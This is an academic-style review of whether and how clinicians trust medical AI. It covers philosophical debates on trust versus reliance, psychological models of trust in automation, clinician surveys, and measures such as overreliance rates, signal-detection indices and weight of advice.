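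It may seem odd to say that a program ought to do anything. Nickel replies that people judge all tools by what they are for. If a hospital installs a program to find lung tumours, a radiologist can reasonably expect it to find them, and can call it a bad program if it doesn't. His argument then moves from the tool to its makers:

1. A clinician who lets software answer a medical question gives it some of her own discretion.
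2. She does so partly because the people who designed and installed it present it as fit for that question.
3. By inviting her to depend on it, they take on a moral obligation to make sure that it is fit.
4. Her trust therefore reaches them through the software, even if she never meets them.

Hardin and others would object that nobody can trust strangers whose motives they know nothing about. Nickel answers with the example of someone stuck at home in quarantine who comes to trust whoever delivers the parcels, without knowing whether it is one person or several. He also raises the harder problem that a program's quality does not always reflect that of its engineers, so a doctor's opinion of the program is not an opinion of its makers. His solution is that the doctor has expectations of the program, and its makers have the duty to see that it meets them.

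In the cancer case, much then depends on what the company promised. If it sold the program for scans like this one and the program read them poorly, the company let down both the radiologist and the patient. If she used the program on a kind of scan the company had warned against, the company may not have broken any commitment.

Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, who also replied to Hatherley, defend a less demanding kind of trust, which they call simple trust. A doctor works with a program long enough to learn its errors, then relies on it without checking much. Nickel objects that such trust places no demands on anyone else. A doctor who stopped checking too soon would have only herself to blame, so only the radiologist would have to answer the man's question.

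The discretionary account has some support. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports that an international panel of experts agreed on a very similar definition, in which trust means giving an AI system discretionary power over a specific task. The panel also agreed that anyone who trusts is open to betrayal. Nickel can reconcile these two claims, because the betrayal would come from the people behind the system.

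Nickel's account fits less well where doctors have no say, since he excludes cases in which people hand over discretion merely because they have no better option. A radiologist whose hospital has replaced her second reader with software may be in that position. If so, she wouldn't count as trusting the software, and it is less clear why its makers should owe her anything special. Perhaps they owe it to the managers who accepted their invitation, but she is the one who has to work with the software.

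### Can a machine carry intentions?

Starke, van den Brule and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional Machines*, defend trust in AI more directly. They first object that Hatherley's concept of trust is too narrow. People speak of trusting bridges and governments, some theories of trust don't require good will, and researchers have studied trust in machines for decades. Hatherley could concede all this and reply that people who say they trust a bridge are only relying on it.

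Starke and colleagues then accept, for the sake of argument, that trust requires motives, and look for motives in machines. They borrow an example from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Many Berlin apartment houses in the early twentieth century had a key that tenants could not pull out after unlocking the front door. To get it back, they had to push it through the keyhole and lock the door again from the other side. The landlord wanted the door locked, but that wish would have achieved little without the key, so Latour describes the key as an agent. Starke and colleagues argue that if a key can carry a motive, an AI system can too.

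Starke and colleagues admit that attributing agency to AI is a strong assumption. Their argument may also prove too much. If a door key has enough agency to be trusted, an alarm clock probably does too, and Baier's distinction between trust and reliance disappears without anyone having shown what was wrong with it. The key example doesn't help explain blame either, since a tenant locked out in the rain would be angry with the landlord. A machine more plausibly reflects the intentions of the people who shaped it, which is also how Starke and colleagues use the word "intentions" in the rest of their paper. This brings their view close to Nickel's.

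The weaker idea is useful for sorting out doubts about a system. "I don't trust Billy with that chainsaw" expresses doubt about Billy's competence if he is four years old, but about his intentions if he is an angry lumberjack. Starke and colleagues separate a system's competence from its intentions, and both from its reliability, by which they mean freedom from breakdowns. A program that detects growths during a colonoscopy might be the most accurate available and still crash halfway through the procedure. A company's financial stake in certain recommendations would be a reason to doubt the intentions built into a system, however accurate it was. That doubt applies to OpenEvidence, which is partly funded by drug advertising. Starke and colleagues consider trust in a system justified once people have properly examined its competence, intentions and reliability, and say people should repeat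 the examination regularly.

The man with cancer would need to find out what went wrong. The software may have skipped part of his scan, or it may be poor at finding small tumours near the heart. Or someone may have set it to raise fewer alarms because busy hospitals prefer that. Only the last looks like a betrayal, and the person who chose the setting is responsible for it.

### Confidence instead of trust

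Another option is to stop asking people for trust. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study of machine learning in the diagnosis of rare disease, takes up Graham's proposal, first made about sharing health data with companies, to speak instead of confidence, meaning assured reliance. Luhmann uses "confidence" differently, for people who have not considered any alternative, whereas someone who wants assurance has considered what could go wrong and expects evidence that it won't.

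*Before and beyond trust* makes a similar case for the word "reliance", on political grounds. The public has repeatedly explained why it doesn't trust the companies that want a part in health care, only to hear more appeals for trust. Such appeals can backfire, as they did with care.data, an English scheme to pool the records of patients in general practice. People who doubt an organisation will avoid depending on it if they can. Baier had noted that most people can't accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will.

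With this change of vocabulary, patients would not have to feel good will towards a software company, but some wrongs would be harder to describe. If the company knew that its program missed tumours like the man's and kept quiet, saying only that his reliance turned out badly would leave out that the company wronged him.

### Why more trust is the wrong goal

The philosopher Onora O'Neill writes that trustworthiness is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for gaining trust (quoted in *In AI We Trust*, Ryan, 2020). Deceivers win trust, and honest people often fail to. A campaign to make doctors trust AI could therefore succeed even if the software did not improve. Developers and buyers should aim to make the software trustworthy and help people judge whether it is.

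Nickel gives an example of O'Neill's point, although he doesn't use it that way. Siau and Wang (2018), in an article for programmers and technology managers, advise that people come to trust an AI more easily if it looks like a humanoid or a loyal pet, which would not make it more accurate.

Baier also denied that trust is always worth having. In her Tanner Lectures, she remarked that members of a death squad may sensibly trust one another. Whether trust is good depends on what people are doing together. If a program sends sick people home, the hospital would be better off if its staff trusted the program less.

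O'Neill's argument leaves open whether software can be trustworthy. Ryan thinks it cannot, and he fears developers will escape responsibility if people talk as though it could. A hospital can follow O'Neill's advice without settling this question, because testing the program and reporting its errors are worthwhile either way.

### When the doctor cannot explain

Patients usually can't test a program for themselves, so they ask the doctor. Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, argues that opaque software threatens the doctor's epistemic authority, meaning her standing to be believed on medical questions. A patient can believe a doctor without understanding all her reasons, but he can ask for them and notice if the answers are inconsistent or lack evidence. An opaque program comes with accuracy figures but gives no reasons for its advice.

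Funer is replying to the philosopher Alex London, who thinks that accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for many years with only a rudimentary idea of how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium works. London adds that a doctor's own judgement is often opaque to everyone else. Funer thinks the difference is that a doctor can answer questions about her judgement.

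The problem is worst when doctor and software disagree. Suppose the radiologist saw a suspicious shadow on the man's scan, but the software marked nothing. She could justify her opinion by pointing to the shadow. If she gives up that opinion because the program is usually right, she can't say what was wrong with it. Funer holds that she then loses her epistemic authority on that point and cannot take responsibility for the conclusion. He doubts that she should leave the choice to the patient, who is even less able to make it.

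If a doctor presents software's finding that a scan is clear as her own, the patient has good reason to feel betrayed, whether or not anyone can trust software. Klincewicz, in *Institutional Trust in Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, expects patients to direct most of their anger at the platform and the institution when AI-assisted care goes wrong. But patients will also have reason to feel betrayed by doctors who adopted the technology too uncritically.

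Funer probably asks too much of doctors when the question is narrow. A radiologist may not know why a program gave one scan a low score, but she may know that it did better than radiologists on thousands of similar scans, and she can explain that reason for relying on it to a patient. Nickel likewise distinguishes grounds for relying on a program from an explanation of a particular output. Doctors also sometimes put together accounts of their own thinking after the event. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* accepts this and asks only that doctors be able to trace their steps or reconstruct them afterwards.

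Funer is more convincing about decisions that involve a patient's values. Whether to continue a harsh treatment depends partly on how the patient weighs a longer life against a more comfortable one, and no accuracy figure can justify an answer. He therefore wants more explanation to be required the more a decision matters for the patient's life. He would allow opaque software for narrowly medical questions, which might include finding a tumour on a scan.

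LLMs complicate his argument because they generate reasons on request. But Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, warn that a plausible explanation may not reflect how the system reached its output, and can then create misplaced confidence. A doctor who repeats such an explanation will sound as if she has regained her authority, although she understands the conclusion no better.

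### What the answers change

Hatherley and Nickel disagree largely about the word "trust". Both hold that software has no good will, that blaming it is pointless, and that the people behind it can be at fault. Given all the facts about the missed tumour, they would probably hold the same people responsible but differ over whether the radiologist had trusted the program or relied on it. Donati (2025) takes a position between them, arguing that dealings with autonomous systems are morally more complex than reliance on inanimate objects but fall short of genuine trust.

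The dispute could become more than verbal if machines changed. The philosopher Karen Jones, whose account of good will Hatherley uses, wrote that people can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Hatherley's argument would not apply to an artificial agent that really had motives and could keep commitments, but an image reader is nowhere near being one.

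Doctors already face a conflict. Hatherley thinks they would have a duty to defer to a system that is more accurate than they are, while Funer thinks they lose the authority to advise if they defer without understanding. A radiologist who sees a shadow that a more accurate program doesn't flag can't fully satisfy both views. She can often order another scan and tell the patient which part of the conclusion is her own.

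A developer's duties depend on which account of trust is right. If trust is just a doctor's habit of not checking, the developer hasn't promised her anything by encouraging it. If Nickel is right, a developer who invites trust through advertising and screen design has a moral duty to tell clinicians honestly where the program fails. Courts may divide legal liability differently.

Hospitals have duties that are easy to overlook. Nickel wants clinicians to know which question they are handing to a program and why it should be trusted to answer it, and he wants its authority limited to that question. A hospital can break these conditions even if the program is accurate. For example, managers might use a diagnostic tool to compare doctors' performance or costs without telling them. The doctors' trust would then be unsound, because they would not have agreed to that use. Kerasidou adds that it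 is unclear who should answer for harm, whether a doctor follows a program's advice or overrides it. A hospital that leaves this unsettled until a patient complains gives its doctors a reason to choose whichever course is easier to defend.

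## How do clinicians decide whether a tool deserves trust?

Psychologists mostly study what leads people to depend on a machine and what makes them stop, rather than whether anyone can truly trust software. A clinician on a busy ward can't study a program's test results before each decision, so she judges it by its record, its makers and what her colleagues say about it. Researchers on medical AI have borrowed three models from other fields that describe how people turn such clues into trust.

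### Three models of trust

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) proposes that people at work trust some colleagues more than others based on three qualities: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular field, so a manager may trust an engineer with a calculation but not with an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Serious doubt about any of these can undermine trust. People also differ in their general willingness to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party.

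A tool needs to be more than predictable to deserve trust. An alert that goes off for every patient with a fever is predictable but of little use to a doctor.

Applied to medical software, the model predicts that doctors will hesitate to use an accurate product if they distrust the motives of the company selling it.

Lee and See adapted these ideas to machines in *Trust in automation*. In their account, trust rests on three kinds of information. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it does it. Process is how the machine works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether it is being used for that purpose. Wong and colleagues point out that these correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence.

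Lee and See predict that trust based on only one of these will be fragile. A doctor who knows only that an alert has been right so far may give up on it after one bad mistake. Another doctor, who knows that the developers had little data on pregnant women, may see a mistake about a pregnant patient as a known limit of the alert.

Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review, *Trust in automation*, drew on 127 studies and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on the task, the workload, the apparent risk and the person's mood. Learned trust comes from what people have heard about a system and from using it. The model predicts that a doctor may trust an alert in the afternoon but distrust the same alert on a frantic night shift, and that her disposition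 will matter less as she gains experience.

The models overlap so much that few findings could favour one over the others. They are more useful for suggesting where a hospital should look when its staff distrust a program. Mayer and colleagues would look at how the seller has behaved, Lee and See at what clinicians can find out about the program, and Hoff and Bashir also at who is using it and under what conditions.

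### One doctor and a sepsis alert

Leila, a hypothetical doctor on a medical ward, hears that her hospital will install software to warn of sepsis. Before she sees any warnings, she has an opinion of it based on an email from managers explaining what it is for and a friend at another hospital who says it never stops beeping.

Both messages may affect how she responds. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, people reacted more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. In another, operators who had read a description of a machine's purpose started with considerable faith in it. Leila's first impression may therefore be too favourable or too harsh, however good or bad the software is.

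A poor first impression of a tool can reinforce itself. A clinician who dismisses the early alerts without looking into them learns little about the software and has no reason to trust it more. A slightly more willing colleague might investigate a few, find some useful and start to depend on the rest. Lee and See think this loop can push people with similar starting attitudes towards either full use or none. Alerts have an advantage over automatic pump controls because a clinician can compare a warning with the patient without acting on it, whereas operators can't watch the controls at work unless they let them take over.

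In the second week the software makes two mistakes. It flags a man whose pulse is fast because his broken hip hurts, and it misses a woman who goes to intensive care with sepsis the next morning. These errors will probably affect Leila's trust more than a similar number of correct alerts. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 participants tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, received a machine's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Over 40 rounds, the machine's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. That task is very different from treating sepsis, but Lee and See report a similar pattern in simulated industrial work.

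Trust also depends on the kind of error. Lee and See found that a small fault with unpredictable effects could damage trust more than a large but constant one. If Leila works out that pain sets off false alarms, she can allow for it. The missed case is more worrying because she can't tell which patient the software will miss next. People who first use a machine when it is unreliable trust it less even after it improves, so if a hospital switches on an alert before adjusting it to local patients, clinicians may still distrust it after the adjustment.

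Trust usually takes time to fall and time to recover. Lee and Moray, whose experiments Lee and See summarise, described the change with a first-order differential equation. In its simplest form, such an equation is

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

where T is a person's present trust, T* is the level at which trust would settle if the machine kept performing as it does now, and τ is a time constant that sets how slowly trust adjusts. Suppose Leila's trust is 80 on a scale of 100, the errors lower T* to 50, and τ is ten shifts. Her trust will be about 61 after ten shifts and 54 after twenty. These numbers are invented, but Lee and Moray's own equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on automation. The delay also means that a doctor may go on trusting a program for weeks after an update has made it worse.

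Hearing what happened to her patients afterwards could correct Leila's impression. She will remember the woman in intensive care more easily than a patient who received antibiotics early and went home on Thursday. If the ward reviewed each week which alerts had come before confirmed sepsis, she would see the successes as well as the failures.

By winter Leila has too many patients. The workload may make her trust the alert less and also check it less, since trust and reliance need not move together. Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, reviewed 40 studies, one of which reported that a heavier mental workload lowered clinicians' trust in AI. Lee and See describe flight simulations in which people with several tasks overlooked failures of a very reliable automatic system, while people who only had to watch the system caught almost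 all of them. Experienced pilots did no better than novices.

After six months Leila responds to most alerts out of habit. People check a machine less often once they trust it highly, so they may miss its occasional faults and trust it even more. Luhmann might say that her trust has turned into confidence, because she no longer thinks about alternatives.

### What clinicians say in surveys and interviews

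Leila's story combines findings from many settings, most of them outside medicine. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians in emergency and intensive care for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. In early 2025, they surveyed 57 doctors, nurses and other staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11. Of those surveyed, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, compared with 47% for a ward patient who was getting worse and 44% each for critically ill patients and emergency patients without a diagnosis.

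This fits the idea of situational trust, since the same people gave different answers as the stakes rose. But when Darla and colleagues interviewed five clinicians about the case of a 54-year-old man with septic shock, the clinicians were sceptical about AI for the first fluids and for antibiotics in an uncomplicated case, where standard protocols already exist. They were more open to it for harder decisions, such as which drug to use to raise his blood pressure. Yet antibiotic selection was the most popular use of AI among the survey respondents.

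Five people are too few to settle the matter, but how ill a patient is doesn't determine how hard the decision is. A doctor may want little help with a very sick patient if she knows exactly what to do. Lee and See report that people rely on automation more when they are less confident in themselves. For example, errors in a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust more in a city they knew well than in an unfamiliar one.

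At Emory, the 22 respondents who had used AI in their work were no more likely than the others to trust it for a stable patient, but the survey was small and could have missed a sizeable effect. Twelve of them named insufficient training as a barrier, and 12 named a lack of trust in the recommendations. All the answers concerned hypothetical patients and mock alerts, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to volunteer.

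The American Medical Association surveyed a much larger group, 1,692 physicians, in January and February 2026. Its headline figure, that 81% use AI or are aware of it in their practice, combines the 72% who use at least one tool with the 9% who are unsure which tools their practice offers. Seventy-six percent said that AI gives them an advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023, but 40% were as concerned as they were excited.

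The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%. A doctor who likes these summaries has learned little from them about whether a different program can find a tumour. In Lee and See's review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in others that worked independently. It is less certain that doctors distinguish as carefully between products that are all labelled "AI".

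### The chance to check

Surveys record clinicians' opinions of a tool, so it also helps to watch them use it. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital who used AI to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and children's bone age. The software's results often differed from a radiologist's first opinion and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. Only one department's radiologists regularly used the results in their final judgements, and they had developed ways of questioning a result and relating it to what they saw themselves.

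Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, gave 24 intensive care clinicians treatment recommendations for real sepsis cases. Some clinicians ignored the advice and some followed it, but clinicians often accepted one part and rejected or postponed another, which the researchers call negotiation. For instance, a doctor might give the recommended fluids now but wait an hour before starting a drug. A hospital that records only whether the doctor accepted the advice would misrepresent this decision with either a yes or a no.

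The software in these two studies is older than today's, but clinicians still want to check a tool's advice. A nurse at Emory told Darla and colleagues, "I only trust AI 50%", and described going through the reasoning again for each patient. *Critical Engagement* (2025) defends this habit on philosophical grounds. It argues that developers should show clinicians how a model reached its recommendation, because clinicians can then decide whether to change their own judgement and may improve their practice.

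How easily a clinician can check a tool's output depends on the task. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in a few seconds. A score for a patient's risk of sepsis tomorrow gives a clinician nothing to look at, and she can't recalculate it by hand. Checking also takes time that the software was supposed to save. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar call for a clear division of work between AI and radiologists. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar says. Dividing the work this way would spare radiologists much of the double-checking, but they would also see less of how the software performs.

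### Colleagues and professional identity

Clinicians who can't check a program themselves often ask someone who can. Mertz and colleagues include a Swedish study of software for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, in primary care. In that study, a recommendation from dermatologists helped support trust. This is sensible, but dermatologists mostly see patients referred by another doctor, so their good experience with the software may not carry over to a family practice, where most moles are harmless.

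Staff at Emory wanted the same kind of help with training. Instead of online courses, they wanted "super users", colleagues who know a new system well and can answer questions on the ward. Several remembered earlier computer systems that had been introduced with little explanation. A trusted colleague can pass on practical knowledge that isn't in the manual, such as which patients set off false alarms. But people also respond to a colleague's opinion when it is wrong, as the gossip experiment showed.

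Clinicians also consider how a tool would affect their role. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about losing skills, and those with less than ten years in practice were more concerned. An intensive care physician at Emory thought that younger doctors were already worse at examining patients. Similar worries existed before AI. Lee and See quote a worker whose plant had moved its controls to computers. The worker missed judging the furnace by the colour of its fire and was uncomfortable "being away from these sights and smells".

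Fear of losing one's job seems to matter less. Ratkevičiūtė and Aliukonis (2025) interviewed 16 family doctors in Lithuania for *Exploring Opportunities and Challenges of AI in Primary Healthcare*. The doctors generally welcomed AI for routine tasks but were cautious about its reliability, and few expected it to replace them. Clinicians at Emory compared AI to ultrasound or an "extra set of eyes", which leaves the doctor in charge. These comparisons may describe present tools accurately, but they are also comfortable for a profession that takes pride in its judgement.

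Responsibility may explain part of this caution. In another experiment that Lee and See describe, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to another person, although the same automatic controller ran it in both cases. When participants knew they were dealing with a machine, their decision to hand over control was more closely related to how much they trusted it. The experimenters suggested that people may share responsibility with a human partner but feel that they alone must answer for a machine. Similarly, a doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion may feel that they share responsibility for the decision.

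*Between map and maze* (Piehl, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 82 papers on health professionals' trust in AI and criticises research that treats trust mainly as the user's decision. If trust is the doctor's choice, she is the obvious person to blame when she trusts too much or too little, and the developer and the hospital escape attention. The paper also warns that clinicians may hesitate to use software that meets every formal standard if its advice conflicts with their intuition or established routine. This hesitation can be reasonable, since a doctor's intuition may have picked up something that the standard left out.

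### Why experience teaches so little

All three models assume that people learn from how a system performs. Participants in the picture-recognition experiment could learn something from each of 40 quick rounds, but clinicians rarely get such clear feedback.

Rare diseases are the clearest case. Suppose one program catches nine of every ten patients with a certain disease, another catches seven, and a doctor sees one such patient a year. Over three years, the better program has a 73% chance of catching all three patients (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the weaker one has a 34% chance. A doctor whose program has caught all three therefore has little idea which one she is using. She could learn more by waiting another ten years, but the company will have replaced the program by then.

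Clinicians can learn just as little about a tool from common diseases if the outcome comes late. A radiologist may learn of a missed tumour years after the scan, when she will hardly remember what the software showed, or she may never learn of it if the patient has moved to another hospital.

Treatment makes it even harder to tell from a patient's outcome whether an alert was right. If Leila gives antibiotics after an alert and the patient stays well, the drugs may have worked, or he may never have had sepsis. A bad outcome is also hard to interpret because, as Sivaraman and colleagues note, patients with sepsis can do badly even when every decision was the best possible.

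When clinicians have no outcomes to check against, they tend to judge software by whether it agrees with them. In one study reviewed by Mertz and colleagues, ear, nose and throat doctors said that trustworthy AI would agree with their own clinical judgement and with expert analysis. At Emory, 84% of respondents rated agreement with clinical judgement as important. Agreement has some value as a first test, because a program that often contradicts experienced doctors on simple cases is probably faulty. But a program that always agreed with a clinician would never correct her, and one that shared her blind spots would seem excellent to her. A program could help her most when she is wrong, but its disagreement in those cases lowers her opinion of it unless she later learns the right answer.

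### What clinicians ask for and what works

Clinicians can say what they think would make them more willing to use a tool, but they may be wrong about what would change their behaviour. The evidence supports some of their requests better than others.

| What clinicians ask for | Who asked for it | Evidence that it builds trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the tool is safe and effective | 88% in the American Medical Association's survey | Laboratory experiments show that trust responds to performance, and more strongly to failures. A printed test result may have less effect than experience. |
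| Explanations | All 57 respondents at Emory | Mixed. Confidence in the AI generally rose among the sepsis clinicians, but a study of biochemistry staff found no gain in trust. |
| Training from colleagues | Interviewees at Emory | Darla and colleagues recorded the preference but did not test the training. |
| A say in which tools to adopt | 85% in the American Medical Association's survey | The survey did not compare doctors who had a say with doctors who had none. |
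| Alerts that leave the choice to them | 10 of 11 interviewees at Emory | The interviewees chose between mock-ups, so their later behaviour is unknown. |

Clinicians may prefer a design that makes a tool less effective. Darla and colleagues showed the clinicians they interviewed two versions of an alert about intravenous fluids. One had buttons to accept or reject a change of fluid. The other changed the order automatically, and the clinician had to cancel the new order to restore the old one. Nearly everyone preferred the buttons, but Darla and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that clinicians comply less with alerts that are easy to bypass. They call this conflict the preference-effectiveness paradox. More compliance helps patients only when the advice is right, so a hospital would need to know the alert's error rate before choosing the automatic version.

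Eight of the 11 also preferred an alert that did not mention AI. One physician said that people were "getting burnt out by the term". The two versions differed in other ways, so the missing label may not explain the choice. If it does, a hospital could make an alert more acceptable by telling doctors less about where the advice came from, but they would have less reason to check it.

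## How can one measure whether trust is well placed?

The clinicians at Emory could say which alert they preferred, but not whether they would follow it when it was right and dismiss it when it was wrong. A pilot experiment published in October 2026 found that asking people how much they trust a particular piece of advice isn't enough to determine this either.

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 people who identified themselves as registered nurses and nine as physicians. Each read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, along with a diagnosis and recommendation from an LLM. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it, how transparent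 it was and how likely they were to act on it. They learned whether it was right only after giving these answers.

On average, the combined rating was about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones. Yet participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones. In one of the two groups, the average rating fell from 5.38 to 3.56 when the first wrong recommendation appeared, but 16 of the 34 participants still accepted it. Participants could express mild doubt in their ratings, but they had to either accept or reject each recommendation.

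These averages don't show that anyone recognised an error and accepted the advice anyway. The participants who suspected an error may have been the ones who rejected the advice. The 50% figure also shouldn't be applied to real wards, because the AI was right less than half the time and the patients were invented. One group had 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted its 50 missing decisions as rejections. Excluding those changes the figures only slightly, to 52% of wrong recommendations accepted and 13% of right ones rejected.

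*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and also concluded that trust ratings can't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may give a high rating to a system that simply agrees with them. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, so the pilot is useful partly because it tested clinicians.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

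Suppose an AI checks 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and is right about 80 of them. Two clinicians, A and B, each accept 80 of its recommendations, but not the same 80. Their acceptance rates would not show this difference.

| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | A: 72, B: 64 | A: 8, B: 16 |
| **Rejected** | A: 8, B: 16 | A: 12, B: 4 |

A's overreliance rate is 40%, because A accepts 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations. B's is 80%. Their underreliance rates, the shares of the 80 right recommendations that they reject, are 10% and 20%. Since each X-ray either shows pneumonia or doesn't, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. A is therefore right in 84 cases and B in 68. The AI alone would have been right in 80, so A does better than the AI and B does worse.

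A vendor could describe A's eight errors as 8% of all cases, 10% of accepted recommendations or 40% of wrong recommendations, but only the last figure, the overreliance rate, shows how well A catches the AI's mistakes. It is also the hardest of the three to estimate when the AI is rarely wrong. If the AI made only two mistakes in 100 cases, a single decision would change the rate by 50 percentage points. This is one reason researchers plant errors in experiments.

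A clinician can lower one rate by raising the other. If B became stricter and rejected half of all recommendations at random, overreliance would fall to about 50% but underreliance would rise to about 50%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general readiness to accept it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI with two standard formulas:

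d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of right advice that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 40% becomes −0.25. Signal detection theory assumes that each recommendation gives the clinician an impression of how sound it is, and that they accept the recommendation if this impression is above some cut-off. Right advice tends to make a better impression than wrong advice, but the bell curves for the two overlap. The distance between their peaks is d′, and c describes where the clinician puts the cut-off. A negative c means that the clinician leans towards accepting.

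For A, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25), or about 1.5. B accepts 80% of both the right and the wrong advice, so d′ is 0, the same as if B accepted advice at random. In the pilot by Choudhury and colleagues, the acceptance rates were 84% for right advice and 50% for wrong advice, which would give a d′ of about 1.0.

### Recording a first answer

These figures are incomplete because a clinician who accepts advice may have given the same answer without it. To find out whether the advice changed the answer, researchers have to record the clinician's own answer before showing the advice. The pilot did not do this, so it can't show how many of the 374 errors came from the AI and how many participants would have made on their own.

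Suppose that A had written down a first answer for each X-ray.

| A's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Cases in which A ends up with the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 16 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 |

The totals match the earlier table, but six of the eight wrong recommendations that A accepted matched a mistake A had already made. When A was right and the AI was wrong, A switched to the AI's answer in only two of 14 cases (14%). When A was wrong and the AI was right, A switched in only half of the 16 cases. Counting only these 30 disagreements lowers A's d′ from 1.5 to about 1.1.

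*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes the strict position that nobody can infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. Other researchers would count all eight of A's errors as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used the broader definition and ten the narrower one, while two examined whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed. A's overreliance is 40% by the broader definition and 14% by the narrower one, so percentages from different studies are often not comparable. The narrower definition is better for measuring the influence of advice. For patient safety, though, the six shared mistakes matter just as much, and the AI's agreement may have made A less likely to notice them.

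Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, two on skin cancer and two on growths found during colonoscopy, and counted only those where the advice contradicted the person's first answer. On average, people rejected 80% of the wrong advice but adopted only 34% of the right advice. A study that measured only overreliance would have missed how often people rejected right advice. These averages give a d′ of roughly 0.4, which means people were not much better than chance at choosing when to change their answer, and a c of about 0.6, which means they mostly kept their first one.

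The researchers then simulated an arrangement in which nobody sees any advice. A person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which would be hard to staff in a hospital short of specialists.

Asking for a first answer can also change how people use advice, because they have to think about the case before seeing the advice. Results from such experiments may not apply to software that shows its score as soon as the doctor opens the scan. Researchers can avoid this problem by having the same clinicians judge the same cases twice. In the colonoscopy study that supplied two of Berger and colleagues' datasets, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 growths from video without diagnostic advice, then did so again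 with it at least two weeks later. Researchers can also compare clinicians who get advice with a separate group who don't, but they can then only estimate how many people the advice swayed.

### Weight of advice

Much medical advice is a number, such as a patient's risk of cancer, and a doctor can accept part of it. Psychologists measure how far a person moves with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

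If a family doctor puts a patient's risk at 10%, a calculator gives 30% and the doctor settles on 15%, the weight the doctor gave the calculator's advice is (15 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the calculator, and 1 means they adopted its figure.

*An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) used this measure with 283 palliative care clinicians, who estimated whether patients would live another two weeks. Everyone received the same advice from a prognostic algorithm, but half were told that it came from another clinician. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.44 when they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.31 when they believed it came from a clinician. The researchers had described the algorithm as being as accurate as a doctor or nurse, which gave participants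 no reason to weight its advice more heavily.

People usually give advice less weight than their own opinion. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* puts the typical average weight given to advice at 0.3. However, *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) found that British family doctors gave a bowel cancer risk calculator about as much weight as their own estimates. Equal weights make sense when the doctor and the adviser are equally accurate and make different mistakes, but a more accurate adviser should get more weight.

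An average can hide differences between individuals. If seven of ten doctors ignore a calculator and three adopt its figure, the average weight is 0.3, although nobody moved three-tenths of the way. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the ratio also becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. A doctor who starts at 28%, hears 30% and ends at 34% has a weight of 3. Bruun and colleagues capped such values at 1 and left out cases where the first estimate equalled the advice, since the formula would divide by zero.

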